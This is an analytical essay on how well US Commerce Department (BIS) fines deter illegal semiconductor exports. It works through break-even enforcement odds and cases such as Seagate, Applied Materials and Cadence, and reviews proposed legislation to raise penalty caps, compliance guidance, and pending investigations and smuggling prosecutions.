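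A company that makes an illegal $10 million sale at a 20 percent profit margin stands to gain $2 million. If the BIS fine is twice the value of the sale, or $20 million, a 10 percent chance of punishment makes the expected fine $2 million, and the company breaks even. If the chance is lower, it profits on average. A fine of four times the value, or $40 million, would deter the company as long as the chance was above 5 percent.

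The break-even chance of a fine is the profit margin divided by the ratio of the fine to the value of the sale. The table shows this chance for two margins, assuming a fined company keeps its profit, because BIS cannot order forfeiture in a civil case.

| Fine | 20% profit margin | 60% profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sale's value | 40% | Even a certain fine is less than the profit |
| Twice the sale's value | 10% | 30% |
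| Four times the sale's value | 5% | 15% |

The cap is based on sales rather than profit, so it deters violations least where profit margins are highest. Chip-design software is probably an example, because an extra copy costs very little to make.

BIS fined Seagate a little more than twice its estimate of the company's profit from Huawei. A fine of that size deters only a company that thinks its chance of being punished is nearly one half or higher. A company that put the chance at one in four would expect to lose, on average, only about half its profit.

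The chance that BIS catches a violation is unknown because nobody can count the violations it misses. BIS has settled at least nine chip-related cases since April 2023. Two of the companies, GlobalFoundries and Bosch, had reported their own violations.

Delay weakens the fine further. Applied Materials settled in February 2026 over shipments that began in November 2020. If a company discounts future costs by 8 percent a year, it treats a fine five years away as about a third smaller. The break-even chance in the first example then rises from 10 percent to almost 15 percent.

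The same arithmetic applies to a company that discovers its own violation. Reporting it halves the possible base penalty but ensures that BIS learns of it. Considering only those two effects, reporting lowers the expected fine only if BIS had a better than even chance of finding out anyway. Raising the cap doesn't change this, because the full and halved fines rise in proportion. Companies still have other reasons to report, since BIS rarely fines those that do and can increase the fine for those that don't.

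### What the calculation leaves out

A company that violates export controls risks a denial order as well as a fine. BIS's denial order against ZTE in 2018 stopped the company's main operations within weeks, and even a small chance of such an order would deter a company that feared the same result. But BIS suspended the orders against Seagate and Applied Materials. Cutting off a large American manufacturer would also hurt its American suppliers and customers, so such a company may doubt that BIS would ever do it.

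Lawsuits can also add to the cost. With the $175 million shareholder settlement, Seagate's sales to Huawei cost more than three times BIS's estimate of the profit. If Seagate had expected to pay both the fine and the settlement itself, the break-even chance of being caught would have been under a third instead of nearly half.

The model also treats a company as one person, when the people who make an illegal sale are often not the ones who bear the fine. Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions on deals with the military university, while the fine fell on the company and its shareholders. Prison is a more direct threat to an employee or manager. ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out that the threat of prison extends to goods made abroad, since wilful violations of the foreign direct product rule are also crimes.

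A company that believes a sale is legal won't compare the profit with the fine, and several of the companies BIS has fined do not seem to have made that comparison. GlobalFoundries shipped wafers illegally because someone entered the wrong name on a form. Seagate and Applied Materials defended their sales with readings of the rules that BIS rejected, although both had received warnings.

Larger fines could still influence such companies earlier, when they decide how much to spend on lawyers, staff and screening software. Peters argues that higher penalties would encourage this investment in compliance. His argument is good for mistakes that a careful company could have caught, such as GlobalFoundries' mistake. It is weaker where the rule is hard to understand, because even a careful company may get it wrong.

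### Peters's case for money and higher fines

Peters told the subcommittee that his staff was "spread thin" and that violators were exploiting this by diverting more goods through more complicated networks. In Becker's terms, he was warning that the chance of punishment was falling. Peters runs the office that would get the extra money, and his written testimony gives no figures for the growth in diversion, but his explanation is plausible.

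The administration's 2026 budget proposed to increase funding for export enforcement by 123 percent. An increase of that size would raise the $87 million the office received in fiscal 2025 to about $194 million. Peters said Congress had recently given BIS more money, which he planned to spend on hiring, data analysis, training and work with other countries. He did not say how much money BIS had received or how large his staff was.

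Peters also argued that enforcement more than pays for itself. In fiscal 2025 his office's cases led to $192 million in criminal and civil penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, which together came to over three times the office's funding. These are the amounts imposed, and they include money that Cadence never had to pay.

Even an accurate revenue figure would not measure deterrence, because enforcement that deterred everyone would raise nothing. Suppose 100 companies break the rules, and BIS catches ten of them and fines each $10 million, raising $100 million. If stronger enforcement then cuts the number of violators to 20, and BIS catches half of them and imposes the same fines, it again raises $100 million, although the number of violators has fallen by 80 percent.

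Cadence accounts for more than half of the money from 2025 penalties, but its illegal sales ended in February 2021, so its fine is poor evidence of how companies behaved in 2025. The number of controlled chips and machines that still reach forbidden customers would be a better measure, but it is much harder to find out.

Peters compared ECRA's fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the government can impose for illegal arms exports. The difference matters mostly for small shipments. If Congress raised ECRA's fixed sum to $1.2 million and changed nothing else, the cap would rise only for transactions worth less than $600,000. The average violation in the Applied Materials case involved more than $1.8 million.

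### The bill to raise the cap

Keith Self, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill that would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) would set the civil maximum at the greater of $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. Self wants violators to face "real, not symbolic, consequences", according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025).

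The maximum fine for sending one $10 million machine would double to $40 million. The maximum for sending 100 small parcels worth $100,000 in total would more than triple, from $37.4 million to $120 million. Applied Materials could have faced a fine of about $505 million under the higher maximum.

The bill would do less in most of the other cases. BIS fined Seagate, GlobalFoundries and Bosch a quarter of the existing cap or less, so it could have fined all three much more without a new law. Under BIS's guidelines, the base penalty in a non-egregious case depends on the transaction value, not the cap. Unless BIS rewrites the guidelines, a higher cap would mainly raise fines in egregious cases, though it could also strengthen BIS's position in settlement talks.

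The new maximum would apply only to violations committed after the bill becomes law. Since BIS often takes years to finish a case, the first large fines under it might not come until the 2030s.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* shows no vote by the full House as of early June. On 24 June, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill with the same stated purpose. It went to the Banking Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. In September, CSIS still described legislation to raise the fines as pending.

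House members also tried to attach related measures to the annual defence bill. Ryan Mackenzie proposed giving the government ten years instead of five to bring a case (Mackenzie, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). That would let BIS charge older shipments, raising the maximum fine for a long series of sales, and make it harder to wait out an investigation.

Thomas Kean proposed a whistleblower programme under the title "Stop Stealing Our Chips Act" (Kean, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Employees often know who the real customer is, as many did at Cadence, so rewarding them for reporting violations could raise the chance that violators are punished more cheaply than hiring investigators would.

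The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, largely along party lines. Picon (2026) reported in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* that the bill faced trouble in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran. In mid-October there were still two versions, one from the House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

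### Inspectors, outreach and clearer rules

In Becker's model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Raising the fine is cheaper because Congress only has to change the amount in the law, while catching more violators requires more investigators, analysts and officers abroad. This is the main economic argument for Self's bill.

There are still good reasons to fund arrests and inspections. A smuggler who works through a shell company with no assets can ignore a fine of any size, but not an arrest. An inspector may also stop a shipment before it arrives, whereas a fine comes after the customer has the goods. SMIC, for example, could have been making chips with Applied Materials' ion implanters for years before Applied Materials paid its fine.

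BIS has a small network for this work. In 2022 Axelrod announced that Phoenix would become the bureau's ninth full field office because the chip industry was growing there, JD Supra reported. At the same April 2026 session, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills to station more export control officers abroad (41 to 3), make it easier to hire experts (42 to 2) and modernise BIS's computer systems (39 to 5). Most members evidently see no conflict between larger fines and better detection.

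The committee also voted 39 to 5 for a bill to help companies comply. That might matter because CSIS's September analysis found that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed, which makes a company's own compliance programme more important. A large chipmaker can pay lawyers to fill the gap, but a small supplier may have nobody whose main job is export control.

*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. It presented four steps that experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia had proposed to keep the compliance burden manageable.

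The rules keep getting harder to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the controls that took effect on 19 November. They require chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to check whether anyone in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The new licence requirement for remote computing exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so a data centre may also need to know what its customers are running.

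An honest company could get any of this wrong. It might also turn down legal business for fear of a fine several times the value of the sale. Guidance from BIS would reduce both problems. It would not stop a seller from hiding the real customer, as some of Cadence's staff did, but it would help BIS punish such a seller, because a company that had received clear guidance would find it hard to claim it misunderstood the rules.

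BIS has also begun to threaten governments that tolerate evasion. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for advanced chips. That could push other governments to police their own companies, which BIS has too few people to do.

### Unfinished cases and smuggling prosecutions

Cases that have not led to a penalty help show how certain punishment is. The largest known case involves Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC had made chips of that design for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denied doing business with Huawei.

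In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating. A $1 billion fine would be more than three times Seagate's. Since fines can reach twice the transaction value, it would imply at least $500 million in illegal sales. By mid-November 2026 BIS had announced no penalty, perhaps because TSMC has a good defence or because the case is slow. A private firm, rather than an inspector checking shipments, discovered the chip when it opened a Huawei product.

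The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is harder to judge. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, had helped Chinese customers evade the controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating possible breaches of Singapore law. Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips. By mid-November 2026, BIS had announced no penalty in this case either.

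Renting computing power to Chinese companies from abroad was legal before the November 2026 rule, so having Chinese customers would not by itself prove that Megaspeed committed a violation. Investigators would need further evidence, for example that chips were moved to China or that someone made a false statement about who was buying them.

Prosecutors have moved faster against alleged smugglers. Peters pointed the subcommittee to indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over advanced AI chips. In the Texas investigation, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

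Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, 400 processors reached China, and investigators stopped two later shipments.

In both investigations, prosecutors brought charges or won guilty pleas within about a year of the last alleged shipments. BIS took more than three and a half years after the last Applied Materials shipment to impose a fine. The comparison is rough, because a large company's sales involve more records and legal argument, and the statistics exclude smugglers who escape notice. But it suggests that the government can punish quickly when it catches a scheme while shipments are still under way.
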